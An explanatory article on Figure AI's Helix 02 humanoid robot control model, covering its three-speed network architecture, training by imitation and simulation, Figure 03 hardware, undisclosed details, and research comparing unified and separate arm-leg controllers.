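# Helix 02: Figure AI's whole-body control model for humanoid robots

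## What Helix 02 is and where it came from

Helix 02 is a learned control system for humanoid robots, which the Californian company Figure AI (usually just Figure) released on 27 January 2026. It uses camera images, touch data and readings from the robot's joints to control the entire body, from the legs to the individual fingers. An earlier model, Helix, controlled only the upper body. Helix 02 runs on Figure 03, the company's third humanoid.

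Figure introduced Helix 02 with a written announcement and a set of films. The announcement, *Introducing Helix 02*, describes the model as a way to join walking and handling objects, two abilities that roboticists had mostly kept apart. Carrying something shifts a robot's balance, and every step changes what it can reach, so earlier robots would walk, stop, steady themselves and only then reach out. Roboticists use the term loco-manipulation for moving and handling objects as one continuous behaviour. In the main film, a robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher during a four-minute run around a kitchen, and Figure states that nobody intervened. Shorter films show finger work, such as taking a single pill out of an organiser or pushing 5 ml from a syringe. Figure's post on X on the day of the release, which appears in Robotic Gizmos' *Introducing Helix 02*, described the model as the company's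 most powerful to date.

For Helix 02, Figure added a fast balance controller, trained on recorded human movement, beneath Helix's two existing layers. It also gave the model touch sensing and palm cameras, which no earlier Figure policy had relied on.

### How a robot learns a task

A humanoid robot is built roughly like a person, with two legs, two arms, a trunk and a head. A motor unit called an actuator drives each joint. Software must determine, many times a second, what every joint should do next. A policy is a learned function that does this based on what the robot senses. In Helix 02, the policy is a set of neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training.

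Helix 02 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a type of policy that takes images and language as input and produces robot movements. Developers commonly build a VLA on top of a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from internet pictures and text how words relate to what is in an image. They hope some of this knowledge carries over into movement. Figure's *Helix*, the announcement of the first model, describes a robot that chose a toy cactus when told to "Pick up the desert item". Helix 02 also started from a ready-made vision-language model, according to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese news report on Helix 02's successor.

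A robot needs more than general knowledge of pictures and words to close its fingers around a cup. Developers often teach such skills through imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy recorded examples. The examples usually come from teleoperation, in which a person remotely controls the robot through a chore while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's commands at each instant. During training, the network receives a recorded observation and outputs an action. The training program measures how far this action is from the one the person took and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. After training on many hours of recordings, the network can control the robot without the person.

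For the first Helix, Figure collected about 500 hours of teleoperated behaviour from several operators on several robots. To label the recordings with instructions, the company showed video clips to a vision-language model and asked what instruction would have led to the action in each clip. The policy learned from these labelled recordings to connect commands with movements.

A policy that learns by copying inherits the faults of its examples, and it can fail badly in situations the operators never encountered. Figure ran into the first problem when it taught Helix to sort packages. According to Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics*, engineers discarded slow or failed demonstrations but kept those in which an operator recovered from a mishap that wasn't the operator's fault. A policy trained on the selected recordings had 40% higher throughput than one trained on the unselected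 set, despite using a third less data. Eight hours of well-chosen demonstrations were enough for this one job. These are Figure's own measurements on a narrow task, but they help explain how the company could add one chore after another during 2025.

In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, a formula scores the result, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. For a walking robot, the formula might add points for moving forward and subtract them for falling. The aim is to raise the expected total score over a whole attempt. This takes an enormous number of attempts, and most of the early ones end in a fall, so engineers usually train in simulation, where thousands of virtual robots can fall without damaging hardware. Moving the policy to a real robot is then hard because simulated friction, weight and timing never quite match those of the real machine.

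After releasing Helix 02, Figure added stair climbing to its balance controller. It trained the controller in simulation on thousands of randomly varied terrains, including computer-generated staircases. It then put the same weights on a physical robot, which the company says climbed real stairs with no further training.

Helix 02 draws on both methods. Figure trained its balance controller by reinforcement learning in simulation to reproduce recorded human movement. Figure's announcement gives neither the training method nor the number of hours for the layers that see and handle objects. Those layers probably learned by imitation, because the first Helix did and Figure describes later chores as a matter of adding data.

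### From Helix to Helix 02

Brett Adcock, who also founded the aircraft company Archer Aviation, started Figure in 2022. IEEE Entrepreneurship's *Figure Promises First General-Purpose Humanoid Robot* attributed the young company's promise mainly to its engineers. Jerry Pratt, then its chief technology officer, had spent 20 years at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. He had also led the team that came second in the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US government contest for disaster-response robots.

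Figure's first robot, Figure 01, appeared in 2023. Its successor, Figure 02, worked in BMW's car plant at Spartanburg, South Carolina, a deployment that both Figure and BMW have described. Torka, in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, writes that the robot placed sheet-metal parts for welding over ten months and supported the production of more than 30,000 cars. Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, puts the number of parts at over 90,000. The work was repetitive and done at a fixed station, which is very different from working in a kitchen.

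Early in 2025 Figure ended its collaboration with OpenAI to build its own models, and in February it showed the first Helix. Two robots running the same weights put away groceries, passing items to each other. New Atlas identified them as Figure 02 robots in *Figure's humanoids start doing tasks they weren't trained for*. Helix controlled the wrists, fingers, torso and head, 35 separate movements in all, but not the legs. Figure said the robots could pick up thousands of household objects that were not in the training data, though it gave no success rate.

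The package work followed a week later, and towel folding came after that. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* says that the network design and training settings were the same as for packages, and only the recordings were new. If that is right, most of the work of adding a chore was now recording people doing it, a large change from programming each movement by hand. This doesn't show that one trained network could do all the chores, since each chore could use the same design with its own weights.

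Helix could already load a dishwasher by early September 2025. In January 2026, Helix 02 added walking across the room, using the cupboards and carrying, with one system controlling both the legs and the hands. Between the two, Figure had taken a step towards this with *Project Go-Big*, a plan to train on large amounts of video filmed from a person's point of view. Figure reported that robots had learned to find their way through cluttered rooms from such video alone, with no robot recordings. Its partner in the project was Brookfield, an asset manager with more than 100,000 homes.

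Brookfield was also an investor. On 16 September 2025, Figure announced more than $1 billion in committed capital at a post-money valuation of $39 billion (Intel Capital, *Figure Exceeds $1B in Series C Funding at $39B Post-Money Valuation*, 2025). A company with that valuation and few robots yet in paying work has strong reasons to show its machines at their best. That is a reason to ask for numbers, though it isn't evidence against any particular film.

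Figure 03 followed in October 2025 and Helix 02 three months later. Figure taught the model to handle more rooms and chores in the spring of 2026, and Helix 2.5 succeeded it on 17 September 2026. Announcing the new model on X, Adcock (2026) said that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and was doing tasks there "without any new training". By contrast, Fox notes that Figure had trained the earlier versions of Helix on data from the places where they would work.

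Two weeks later, the company retired most of its Figure 02 robots in a publicity stunt, having them jump into molten steel at a foundry in Finland. Figure's *F.02 Decommission* (2026) describes a training method close to the one behind Helix 02's balance. The engineers used the movements of stunt performers as a reference and trained a policy in simulation to jump.

### The robot

Figure 03 is 5 feet 8 inches (173 cm) tall and weighs 61 kg. Figure says it can carry 20 kg, about a third of its own weight, operate for five hours, and move at up to 1.2 metres per second, a little slower than most people walk. The robot can easily carry a stack of plates, and its sensors matter more than its strength for household work.

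The head cameras have twice the frame rate of those on Figure 02, a quarter of the delay, and a 60% wider field of view per camera. The shorter delay lets the policy correct the robot's movements sooner. Each palm also has a camera, which shows what the fingers are about to close on. This helps when the robot reaches into a cupboard, where its arm or the door can block the view from the head.

The fingertips contain touch sensors that Figure developed itself, after deciding that the ones on the market would not survive daily use. Figure says each can detect a force of about three grams (0.03 newtons), roughly the weight of a paperclip. That number describes what a fingertip can feel, so it does not support nextpit's claim that the robot can grasp objects as light as three grams. The sensitivity is meant to let the policy notice when an object starts to slip and tighten the grip before it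 falls. Figure 02 had a cruder sense of touch. Figure's *Scaling Helix* describes feeding the forces that robot exerted back into the policy. The robot has one more sense, proprioception, which measures the positions and speeds of its joints and the motion of its body. All of these specifications come from the manufacturer.

The sensors also make it safe to infer that the robot in the kitchen film was a Figure 03, although Figure's caption says only "A Figure robot". The same announcement lists palm cameras and fingertip sensors among the inputs to Helix 02 and describes both as new with Figure 03, so an older robot could not have supplied those inputs. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* also attributes the hardware to Figure 03. However, Tangermann, in *New Helix Video Shows Robot Loading and Unloading Dishwasher Pretty Damn Well*, identifies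 the robot as Figure 02, and Ngo (2026), in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*, calls it Helix 02, which is the name of the software. These mistakes are easy to make because the names Figure 02 and Helix 02 share a number, and because a dishwasher film from the previous September did show a Figure 02, as Red Hot Cyber's *Figure 02, the robot that loads the dishwasher with precision* (2025) records.

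### The evidence available

Figure has not published a paper on Helix 02 or released its code or trained model. Other laboratories therefore cannot run the system, test it on chores they choose or check how much each part contributes. Some companies disclose more about their robot models. Physical Intelligence, for example, published a paper, *π0.5* (2025), when it introduced a VLA meant for unfamiliar homes.

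The remaining evidence varies widely in quality. The company's technical account gives specific design details, including network sizes and speeds, but readers have to take it on trust. Open experiments by other groups can show whether this type of method works, but not whether Figure's version does. The filmed demonstrations show that a robot did a task at least once, and long public runs make failures harder to hide. Figure also ran its own trial of Helix 2.5 in 30 homes and counted successes and failures, but this is only indirect evidence about Helix 02. Journalists and robotics specialists have also given their judgement, mostly after watching the same films as everyone else.

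## Three networks at three speeds: the company's technical account

Helix 02 consists of three neural networks that run at the same time but at different speeds. The slowest, System 2, interprets camera images and instructions and sets the current goal. System 1 turns that goal and the robot's sensor readings into targets for all the joints, 200 times a second. System 0 drives the motors towards those targets 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot upright. Almost everything known about this design comes from two announcements by Figure, one for each version of the model, and the earlier one is much more detailed.

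In a 2011 book, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised the names System 1 for fast, intuitive thinking and System 2 for slow, deliberate thinking. In robotics, the names mostly indicate speed. *The 3-Layer System 0/1/2 Architecture* (2026), a chapter of an online survey of humanoid robots, says that NVIDIA gave the same names to the two halves of its humanoid model GR00T N1, and credits Figure with adding the third layer.

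The speeds differ because large networks take longer to run. System 2 in the original Helix had 7 billion weights and ran 7 to 9 times a second (7 to 9 Hz). A robot walking at Figure 03's top speed would cover 13 to 17 cm between updates, and updates that far apart would come too late to catch a stumble. Running the same network at 1,000 Hz would take more than 100 times as much computing. Figure therefore uses smaller networks for work that needs faster updates.

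### System 2: scene and instruction

In Helix 02, System 2 takes in the scene and an instruction, such as "Carry the bowls to the counter", and puts the necessary behaviours in order. Figure says System 2 does not plan footsteps or work out how the arms and legs should move together. It outputs a series of latents, which are lists of numbers that carry meaning from one part of a network to another in place of words.

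The announcement of the original Helix explains this step more fully. Figure built that model's System 2 on an open-weight vision-language model, whose weights anyone can download. The network received a camera image, the positions of the wrists and fingers, and a command in ordinary language, and condensed them into a single latent for System 1. During training, the numbers in the latent came to represent whatever helped System 1 reproduce the recorded movements, rather than anything an engineer had chosen. A latent is therefore very hard to check for mistakes, unlike a plan written in words, which an engineer can read.

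Figure gives no size or rate for System 2 in Helix 02. The survey *The 3-Layer System 0/1/2 Architecture* lists it as a 7-billion-parameter model running at 7 to 9 Hz and cites Figure's announcement, which contains neither number. Both numbers match the original Helix, so the survey probably carried them over. Figure may well have kept the same model, but it has not confirmed this. The survey also treats the size of the original Helix's System 1 as undisclosed, although Figure had published it.

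### System 1: from sensing to joint targets

System 1 is a transformer, the network design behind most language models, which learns how strongly each part of its input should affect the others. In Helix 02 it takes in the latents from System 2, images from the head and palm cameras, fingertip touch readings and proprioception for the whole body. It outputs joint targets, roughly the position each joint should move to next, from the legs to the individual fingers.

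The original System 1 had 80 million weights, and System 2 was almost 90 times as large. According to the survey, NVIDIA divided GR00T N1 much more evenly, with 1.34 billion weights in System 2 and about 860 million in System 1, so the sizes in Helix 02 are hard to guess from the two-part design alone.

The original Helix controlled 35 degrees of freedom, or independent movements, including the bending and spreading of the fingers. For each arm, the network output the desired position and orientation of the wrist. Another program then had to find shoulder and elbow angles that would put the wrist there. Figure does not describe that program, which was probably conventional control code. Helix 02 outputs targets for the joints themselves. Figure has not published its number of degrees of freedom, but with the legs added it is almost certainly above 35.

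Figure trained both layers of the original Helix together on its teleoperated recordings. Two lines describe the calculation:

latent = System 2 (earlier observation, command)

predicted action = System 1 (current observation, latent)

Each observation consists of a camera image and the robot's own state. Imitation learning adjusted the weights of both networks at once. Because the corrections passed back through the latent, an error in wrist position could change how System 2 encoded the command.

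System 2 received an earlier observation because it is slower. On the robot, the two networks ran on separate graphics processors, and System 2 kept updating the latent in shared memory. System 1 used the latest one available, so neither network waited for the other. At the published rates, System 1 used each latent for 22 to 29 consecutive steps, and the latent was always slightly out of date. Figure built the same delay into training so that System 1 would learn to combine an old goal with fresh sensor readings. The Helix 02 announcement says only that System 1 "remains a transformer conditioned on System 2 latents". That suggests a similar arrangement but doesn't confirm the joint training or the delay.

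System 1 outputs joint targets at 200 Hz, but it may process new camera images less often. In *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, a later post about two robots making a bed, Figure writes that each robot has to update its predictions "tens of times per second". The wording may be loose, or each pass through the network may produce several sets of targets, as in GR00T N1, which outputs 16 actions at a time. However, Figure described the original System 1 as a 200 Hz loop that always used the latest observation.

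### System 0: from targets to motors

System 0 is a whole-body controller, a low-level network that coordinates all the joints so that the robot carries out a motion without falling. It has 10 million weights. Figure lists two inputs, the state of all the joints and the motion of the robot's base (how its body is moving and tilting). The joint targets from System 1 must also be an input, since Figure says that System 0 tracks them. System 0 sends commands to the actuators at 1,000 Hz.

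The list doesn't include cameras or touch sensors. If the list is complete, System 0 has no direct information about obstacles or about whether a hand is holding a glass, so System 1 would have to avoid the obstacles and protect the glass.

Figure says the network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. The line count doesn't show that the robot balances better without that code. Boston Dynamics and Agility Robotics still use hand-derived controllers at this level, according to *The 3-Layer System 0/1/2 Architecture*. These calculate the force for each joint from equations that include friction and joint limits. Engineers can inspect the equations and prove some properties of the controller. A learned network is harder to check and may behave badly in conditions its training did not cover.

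The table compares the two versions of the model, using only values that Figure has published.

| | Original Helix, February 2025 | Helix 02, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| System 2: size | 7 billion weights | Not disclosed |
| System 2: rate | 7–9 Hz | Not disclosed |
| System 2: output | One latent, continually updated | A sequence of latents |
| System 1: size | 80 million weights | Not disclosed |
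| System 1: rate | 200 Hz | 200 Hz |
| System 1: sensors | Cameras, wrist and finger positions | Head and palm cameras, fingertip touch, whole-body proprioception |
| System 1: output | Upper body, 35 degrees of freedom | Joint targets for the whole body, number not disclosed |
| System 0 | None | 10 million weights, 1,000 Hz |
| Robot recordings | About 500 hours | Not disclosed |

### The arithmetic of a four-minute run

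A new set of joint targets arrives every 5 milliseconds, and System 0 issues motor commands every millisecond, so it takes five steps for each set of targets. If the target for a knee changes from 40 to 41 degrees, System 0 could receive the full change at once and work towards it over five steps, or the software could feed it in gradually, a fifth of a degree at a time. The second method, called interpolation, gives smoother motion. *The 3-Layer System 0/1/2 Architecture* describes it as the usual choice in the industry, but Figure hasn't said whether Helix 02 uses it.

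Over the four minutes of the dishwasher film, these rates give about 48,000 sets of joint targets and 240,000 sets of motor commands. Figure counted 61 actions in the run, so the average action lasted just under four seconds and required nearly 800 sets of targets and 4,000 sets of commands. If System 2 still ran at its old rate, it produced roughly 1,700 to 2,200 latents, or about 30 per action. These totals are the stated rates multiplied by the time, since Figure has not published a log of the run.

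The totals are a poor measure of how hard the task was. Two sets of targets 5 milliseconds apart are usually almost identical, and a small error in one can disappear in the next. Figure nevertheless describes the bed-making run, which took under two minutes, as "thousands of consecutive correct decisions". Doubling the control rate would double that number without making the task harder. The count of 61 actions is a better measure of the kitchen task's length, though it depends on what Figure counts as one action.

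### Closing a drawer with the hip

In the kitchen film, the robot closes a drawer with its hip because its hands are full. Figure reports the movement but does not explain how the three layers produced it. The steps below are inferred from the layers' published inputs and outputs.

System 2 receives images of the open drawer and produces a latent that sets the goal. That goal may be to close the drawer or something broader, such as putting the dishes away. According to Figure, System 2 does not have to specify how the limbs work together, so the use of the hip probably comes from System 1. System 1 could have learned it from recordings of someone closing a drawer that way with full hands. But the latent may already distinguish a push with the hip from a push with the hand.

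System 1 combines the latent with the current sensor readings. The fingertip sensors register the pressure of the dishes, and the palm cameras show them close up. The head cameras may show the drawer, although the dishes could block part of the view. System 1 then outputs one set of targets for the entire body. The fingers keep their grip and the arms hold the dishes steady, while the legs shift the robot's weight and move the pelvis sideways. If the torso has to lean, System 1 can adjust the arms in the same set of targets, whereas a separate walking program would have to pass information about the lean to a separate arm program.

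System 0 moves the joints towards the targets. When the hip meets the drawer, the drawer pushes back. Figure mentions touch sensors only in the fingertips, so the robot probably has to detect this contact indirectly, from joints that lag behind their targets or a body that slows and tilts. System 0 receives those readings and can change the commands to the ankles and knees within about a millisecond. It receives no camera images, so it cannot distinguish a drawer from a wall and can only respond to the force as a disturbance to the robot's balance. A half-second push would involve 100 sets of targets and 500 sets of commands.

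Once the drawer is shut, the robot has to stop pushing. To signal when a task was done, System 1 in the original Helix output an estimate of the percentage completed along with each action. Figure says this made it easier to link one behaviour to the next, but doesn't mention the signal for Helix 02. The cameras could show that the drawer is closed, and the joint readings would show that the hip had stopped moving. System 2 could then set the next goal.

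### Is it a single network?

Figure calls Helix 02 "a single neural system" and writes that it connects every sensor to every actuator through "a single unified visuomotor neural network". Press coverage repeated the second, stronger description. The Decoder opened its article by saying that a single neural network controls the robot, then described three tiers further down.

In Figure's technical description, System 1 receives data from all the sensors and sends joint targets to System 0, which commands the actuators. This contradicts the claim that one network connects the sensors directly to the actuators, although the claim is accurate for System 1 if "actuators" means joint targets.

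The phrase "a single neural system" is easier to defend, because one network, System 1, sets the targets for both the legs and the fingers. The robot does not have to switch between a walking program and a grasping program. Learned networks also handle each main stage between the camera image and the motor command. Both features distinguish it from a robot that uses a learned policy for its arms and hand-written code for its legs.

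The phrase is misleading if it suggests that Figure trained the whole system as one. The company used similar language for the original Helix, describing "a single set of neural network weights" while giving separate sizes for System 1 and System 2. That description was reasonable because both networks learned from the same recordings in one training run, and corrections passed from one to the other. System 0 learned separately, entirely in simulation, so recordings of chores on real robots did not shape its weights, and a mistake such as a badly placed cup could not lead to a correction in how it balances.

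Training System 0 separately lets engineers put it through a huge number of simulated falls without also having to simulate dishes, cloth and camera images. They can also improve it on its own, as Figure later did when it trained the balance controller on stairs. But System 1's targets have to be movements that System 0 can carry out. If the target step is too long, System 0 must either depart from the target or risk a fall. Figure hasn't said whether operators recorded chores with System 0 already running, which would reduce this problem by limiting the examples to movements System 0 could carry out.

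"Single" could also mean that one set of weights does every chore. Figure states that the same network produced the finger movements and the walking in the kitchen, but not that it also handled the pills and the syringe. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* describes "a single model" that learns new abilities from more examples. More specifically, it claims that the architecture stayed the same. As with towel folding, this leaves open whether each chore had its own weights. Helix 2.5 did use separate weights. The Korean summary *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) notes that Figure adapted one base model into three policies, one per chore. That makes separate weights plausible for Helix 02 as well.

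### What Figure has not disclosed

Apart from the sizes and rates missing from the table, the most important gap in Figure's account concerns memory. Figure writes that the robot "maintains task state across minutes of execution", meaning that it keeps track of what it has done and what remains, but does not explain how. Often the robot's current view is enough, since an empty rack shows that the unloading is finished. But a half-full rack looks much the same during unloading and reloading, and the robot did both in one run, so something besides the view of the rack must indicate which stage it has reached. System 2 might process earlier images or carry information forward in its latents, or a separate program could keep a list of steps and give System 2 one instruction at a time.

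The last possibility matters because a robot that works out the order of 61 actions from one general request is doing more than one that receives a new instruction every few seconds. Both would fit Figure's statement that the run was autonomous and not teleoperated. Figure says the robots in its bedroom demonstration switched between types of handling "without scripted handoffs between subtasks". In its kitchen announcement, Figure criticises systems that rely on such handoffs, but doesn't say what instructions the robot received or when.

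Figure also leaves out how much robot data went into System 1 and System 2, and how much of it showed this chore. The 1,000 hours of human movement that the company advertises taught System 0 to move and balance, so they don't indicate how many examples of loading a dishwasher the upper layers needed. The source of the examples matters as much as the number, because practice in the same kitchen would make the task considerably easier than it looks in the film. 华尔街见闻 includes the dishwasher run among the tasks that Helix 02 learned from data collected where the robot would work.

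It is also unclear what computing hardware Helix 02 uses. The original Helix ran entirely on two low-power graphics processors inside the robot. Figure says the robot in the kitchen film used only onboard sensors, but this leaves open where the networks ran. *The 3-Layer System 0/1/2 Architecture* lists Helix 02 as fully onboard, which is likely because the original was. Figure gives no measurement of the total delay between a change in the room and the robot's response, which can't be calculated from the control rates alone.

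The company also has not described what happens when a layer fails. If System 2 stalls, System 1 could continue for a while with the last latent, as it already does between updates. Losing System 1 would be more serious because System 0 would have no new targets, and a two-legged robot that freezes mid-step can fall. According to the survey, other manufacturers provide a conventional backup controller for such cases.

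## One controller or several: the argument and the experiments

In Helix 02, one network sets the targets for the legs, trunk, arms and fingers, whereas most humanoid systems use separate controllers for the legs and arms. Figure presents the single-network design as the answer to a problem that has held robots back for decades. Several research groups published experiments in 2025 and 2026 that bear on this claim, and a few tried both designs on the same robot.

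### Why walking and handling interfere

A robot that stands still stays upright only while its centre of mass, the average position of all its weight, is above the area its feet cover. Anything it holds becomes part of that average. A load held in front moves the combined centre of mass forward by

shift = (load × distance) / (robot's mass + load)

where the distance runs from the robot's own centre of mass to the load. Figure 03 weighs 61 kg. If it holds 2 kg of plates 0.5 m ahead, the shift is 1 / 63 m, or about 1.6 cm. With 20 kg, the most Figure says it can carry, held at 0.4 m, the shift is 8 / 81 m, or about 10 cm.

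Figure has not published the length of the robot's feet. A person of the same height has feet about 26 cm long, which leaves 13 cm between the middle of the foot and the toes. If the robot's feet are the same length, the plates use up an eighth of that margin and the heavy load uses up three-quarters. The robot can recover some of the margin by leaning backwards, but leaning also moves its hands.

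Walking leaves less room because the robot stands on one foot for part of every step, and a foot 10 cm wide offers only 5 cm on either side of its middle. The same plates held half a metre out to the side would use a third of that. Braking also shifts forward the point where the feet press on the floor. In the simplest model of walking, which treats the body as a single mass at height h, slowing down at a rate a moves that point by h × a / g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the centre of mass is 0.9 m up and the robot stops from 1.2 metres per second within a second, the point moves 11 cm. With 20 kg in its arms, the robot would need about 21 cm of foot in front of its middle, which it doesn't have. It would have to lean back, brake more gently or take another step, and a walking controller with no information about the load would have no basis for selecting one of these responses.

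Leg movements disturb the hands as well. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) calculated in *BEHAVIOR ROBOT SUITE* that bending a knee-like joint on their wheeled robot by 10 degrees could move its hands by up to 14 cm. If a controller positions the hand relative to the trunk, whatever the hand is holding moves whenever the trunk sways. *Kinematics-Aware Multi-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Force-Capable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2025) describes this problem in a robot whose arm and leg policies were trained separately. Adding a third policy to adjust the arms' targets as the legs move kept the hands close to a height of 0.9 m, as pushing a cart requires.

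### Separate controllers and state machines

Engineers have traditionally avoided this interference by using a state machine to separate walking from reaching. A state machine is a program that is always in one of a fixed list of states and switches to another when some condition is met. To fetch a plate, the robot might walk until the counter is within reach, stop, wait until its body is steady, reach, close its fingers and then walk again. Each state has its own controller. The walking controller makes the robot walk at a given speed in a given direction, and the arm controller calculates the joint angles that put the hand in the right place. Because the robot hardly moves its arms while walking, or its feet while reaching, neither controller needs much information about the other.

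Many newer systems let the robot reach without stopping its walk, but they still control the arms and legs separately. *OpenHLM* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which one program positions the arms while a learned controller moves the legs. The leg controller takes only a walking speed and a body height as commands, so the rest of the system can't direct where a foot goes, and the legs serve much as a set of wheels would.

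Optimisation-based whole-body control takes another route and calculates the forces for all the joints together. Hundreds of times a second, a program looks for the joint torques (turning forces) and foot forces that bring the hands, trunk and feet closest to their intended motion, under conditions such as these:

- the torques and foot forces must add up to the robot's actual acceleration, as the laws of motion require
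- the sideways force on each foot must not exceed the downward force times a friction coefficient
- the centre of pressure must stay inside the foot
- every torque and joint angle must stay within its limits

A 61 kg robot on one foot presses down with about 600 newtons. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the foot would slip if a motion needed more than 300 newtons sideways, so the program rejects any such motion. Engineers decide in advance which aim takes priority when two conflict, usually putting the robot's balance ahead of the hand's position.

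This method already treats the body as a whole, without learning. Whether to use one controller or several is therefore a separate question from whether to learn the controller or derive it, although Figure's announcement conflates the two. But the equations need an accurate model of the robot and of what it is holding. If a pan is heavier than expected, the calculated torques will be wrong. Some researchers combine equations with learning, as in *Safe Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation via Combined Model and Learning-based Control* (2026).

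### The case against handoffs

Figure calls the handoffs in a state machine "slow, brittle to reason over, and unnatural". The complaint about speed is easy to accept, since a robot loses time when it stops and steadies itself before each reach. Brittleness is more serious, because every state assumes that the previous one ended well, and a robot can finish walking in a place that satisfies the program but leaves the cupboard handle out of reach. *WholeBodyVLA* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same weakness in systems that choose between ready-made skills, where the robot often ends its walk in a posture that is unstable or unsuitable for the next action.

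Dividing the body between two controllers that run together avoids the stops but has other drawbacks. *PILOT* (2026) warns that the two may pursue conflicting goals, and *ULC* (2025) argues that the division limits coordination however well each half works. Both papers introduce a unified controller, so they too are arguing for their own designs. Figure gives no measurements of how much time its earlier robots lost to handoffs or how often handoffs failed.

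### The case for separate parts

The most practical argument for separate controllers is that they are easier to train. A policy that controls fewer joints has fewer combinations to learn, and *PILOT* concedes that divided systems train more efficiently. A policy that learns whole-body control by imitation also needs recordings of people driving the robot's whole body, which Jiang, Chen and colleagues consider too expensive to collect at scale.

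Equations also make limits explicit, so an engineer can change a knee's maximum torque and check that the solver stays within it. A program can cap a learned network's output too, but capping a knee command mid-step may cause a fall.

Faults are also easier to find in a modular system, for similar reasons. If a robot drops a plate, engineers can check whether it misjudged the plate's position, stopped too far away or gripped too weakly. *The 3-Layer System 0/1/2 Architecture* contrasts this with learned systems, where engineers may be able to say only that the network's input was unlike its training data. The survey adds that factories must be able to diagnose faults before they can certify robots to work near people.

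A fixed boundary can also limit what a vision policy can do. *VIRAL* (Xue, Ben and colleagues, 2025) has its policy send commands to an existing body controller, partly because this confines the policy to "a safe and reliable region of humanoid motions". This protection covers only the motion, so a robot can stay within every joint limit and still put a glass down on the edge of a shelf.

Helix 02 keeps some of these advantages because it is also divided, though by speed rather than by limb. Engineers can record the targets that System 1 sends to System 0 and compare them with the robot's movement, which would help show whether a fall began with a bad target or with a failure to follow a good one. They could also restrict the targets before System 0 receives them. Figure hasn't said whether it does either. The design does give up the equations at the lowest level of control.

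### Coordination on wheels

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested whole-body coordination on a robot that cannot easily fall over. The Galaxea R1 has two arms, a bending torso and a wheeled base, with 21 independent movements. The team taught it five household chores by teleoperation, including collecting bowls from a table and putting them in a dishwasher. The robot attempted each chore 15 times. It completed an average of 58% of its attempts from start to finish, and 93% on its best chore.

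The policy first predicts how the base will move, then the torso based on the base, and finally the arms based on both. If the base is about to stop short, the arms can reach further. This step-by-step policy completed whole chores 13 and 21 times as often as the two comparison policies, which predicted all 21 movements at once. When trying to close a toilet lid, one comparison policy kept backing away without moving its torso or arms to compensate, and it never succeeded. Over the five chores, the comparison policies caused 29 and 10 collisions or motor shutdowns, while the step-by-step policy caused one.

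The policies also processed camera data differently, so those ratios overstate the effect of the ordering. A cleaner test removed only the ordering from the team's policy, and success fell by up to 53%. Evidently, it is not enough for one network to control every joint if it predicts each joint's output independently. Figure says that System 1 controls all the joints, but it doesn't say whether the outputs for some joints depend on those for others.

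### Legs and arms together or apart

*OpenHLM* contains the closest open test of Figure's argument, and Hu and colleagues cite Helix 02 as an example of the kind of system they studied. They tested two setups on the Unitree G1, a Chinese-made humanoid about 1.3 m tall that many laboratories use. In one setup, an operator controlled the robot's arms while a separate controller made it walk. In the other, a headset, hand controllers and leg trackers captured the movement of the operator's whole body. Software converted that movement into targets for all 29 of the robot's joints, and a motion-tracking controller followed them.

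The team recorded 40 demonstrations per task with each method, trained a VLA for each method and ran every task five times. It scored progress rather than complete success, so a robot that managed two of three steps received 67%.

| Task | Separate legs and arms | All joints together |
|---|---|---|
| Carry a can to a mat | 67% progress, 42 footsteps, 37 seconds | 87% progress, 12 footsteps, 40 seconds |
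| Move a cup to a lower shelf | 93% progress, 38 footsteps, 34 seconds | 80% progress, 11 footsteps, 42 seconds |
| Open a pedal bin and drop in a bottle | Not possible | 85% progress, 10 footsteps, 30 seconds |

Each method did better on one of the first two tasks, but given the spread between runs, five attempts are too few to say which is better at either. The separate controller offers no way to command a foot, so no amount of training would let the robot press the bin's pedal. Helix 02 lifts the dishwasher door with its foot and closes a drawer with its hip, which a system with this kind of leg controller could not learn to do on purpose.

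Joint control also gave smoother movement. In the recorded demonstrations of the can task, the separately controlled robot shook more than twice as much and shuffled in small steps. It still finished both tasks a little sooner, which shows that separate controllers need not be slow. This doesn't refute Figure's complaint about slowness, which concerns robots that stop between states.

The VLA's earlier training made a larger difference than either gap in the first two rows. On four tasks, a network already trained on other robots averaged 91% progress, compared with 60% for one trained only on images and text and 42% for one that started from random weights. Those other robots all had fixed or wheeled bases, so what the network had learned about using arms carried over to a robot with legs.

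Simulated comparisons are just as mixed. *CWI* (2026) compared its whole-body controller with one that used separate policies for the upper and lower body. The divided controller's success rate was less than 0.1% higher, but it followed arm movements less accurately. *LocoManiLab* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) paired two VLAs with five controllers on ten bathroom tasks. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 had its highest success rate on short tasks with a controller that used separate policies for the legs and upper body. Even in successful runs, that controller fell more often than SONIC, which tracks the movement of the whole body. SONIC used the least mechanical power but did not always have the highest success rate. Each pairing had its own demonstrations and command format, so these results don't isolate the effect of the controller.

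### One model above a separate leg controller

*WholeBodyVLA* is a compromise between one controller and several, though its name suggests a single one. About ten times a second, its VLA outputs joint angles for the arms and a simple command for the legs, which specifies forward or backward movement, sideways movement, turning, and standing height. A separate learned controller converts the command into leg movements.

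Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested it on AgiBot's X2 humanoid, using three tasks of two parts each, with 25 trials of each part. The system succeeded in 117 of 150 trials (78%), compared with 96 (64%) for a modular pipeline with its own navigation. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but 18 of the 21 extra successes came from one task, in which the robot squatted to lift a box, then rose and turned with it. When pushing a loaded cart, the system succeeded in 45 of 50 trials and the pipeline in 44. Deciding arm and leg movements together seems to have helped most where the task changed the robot's posture and load at the same time.

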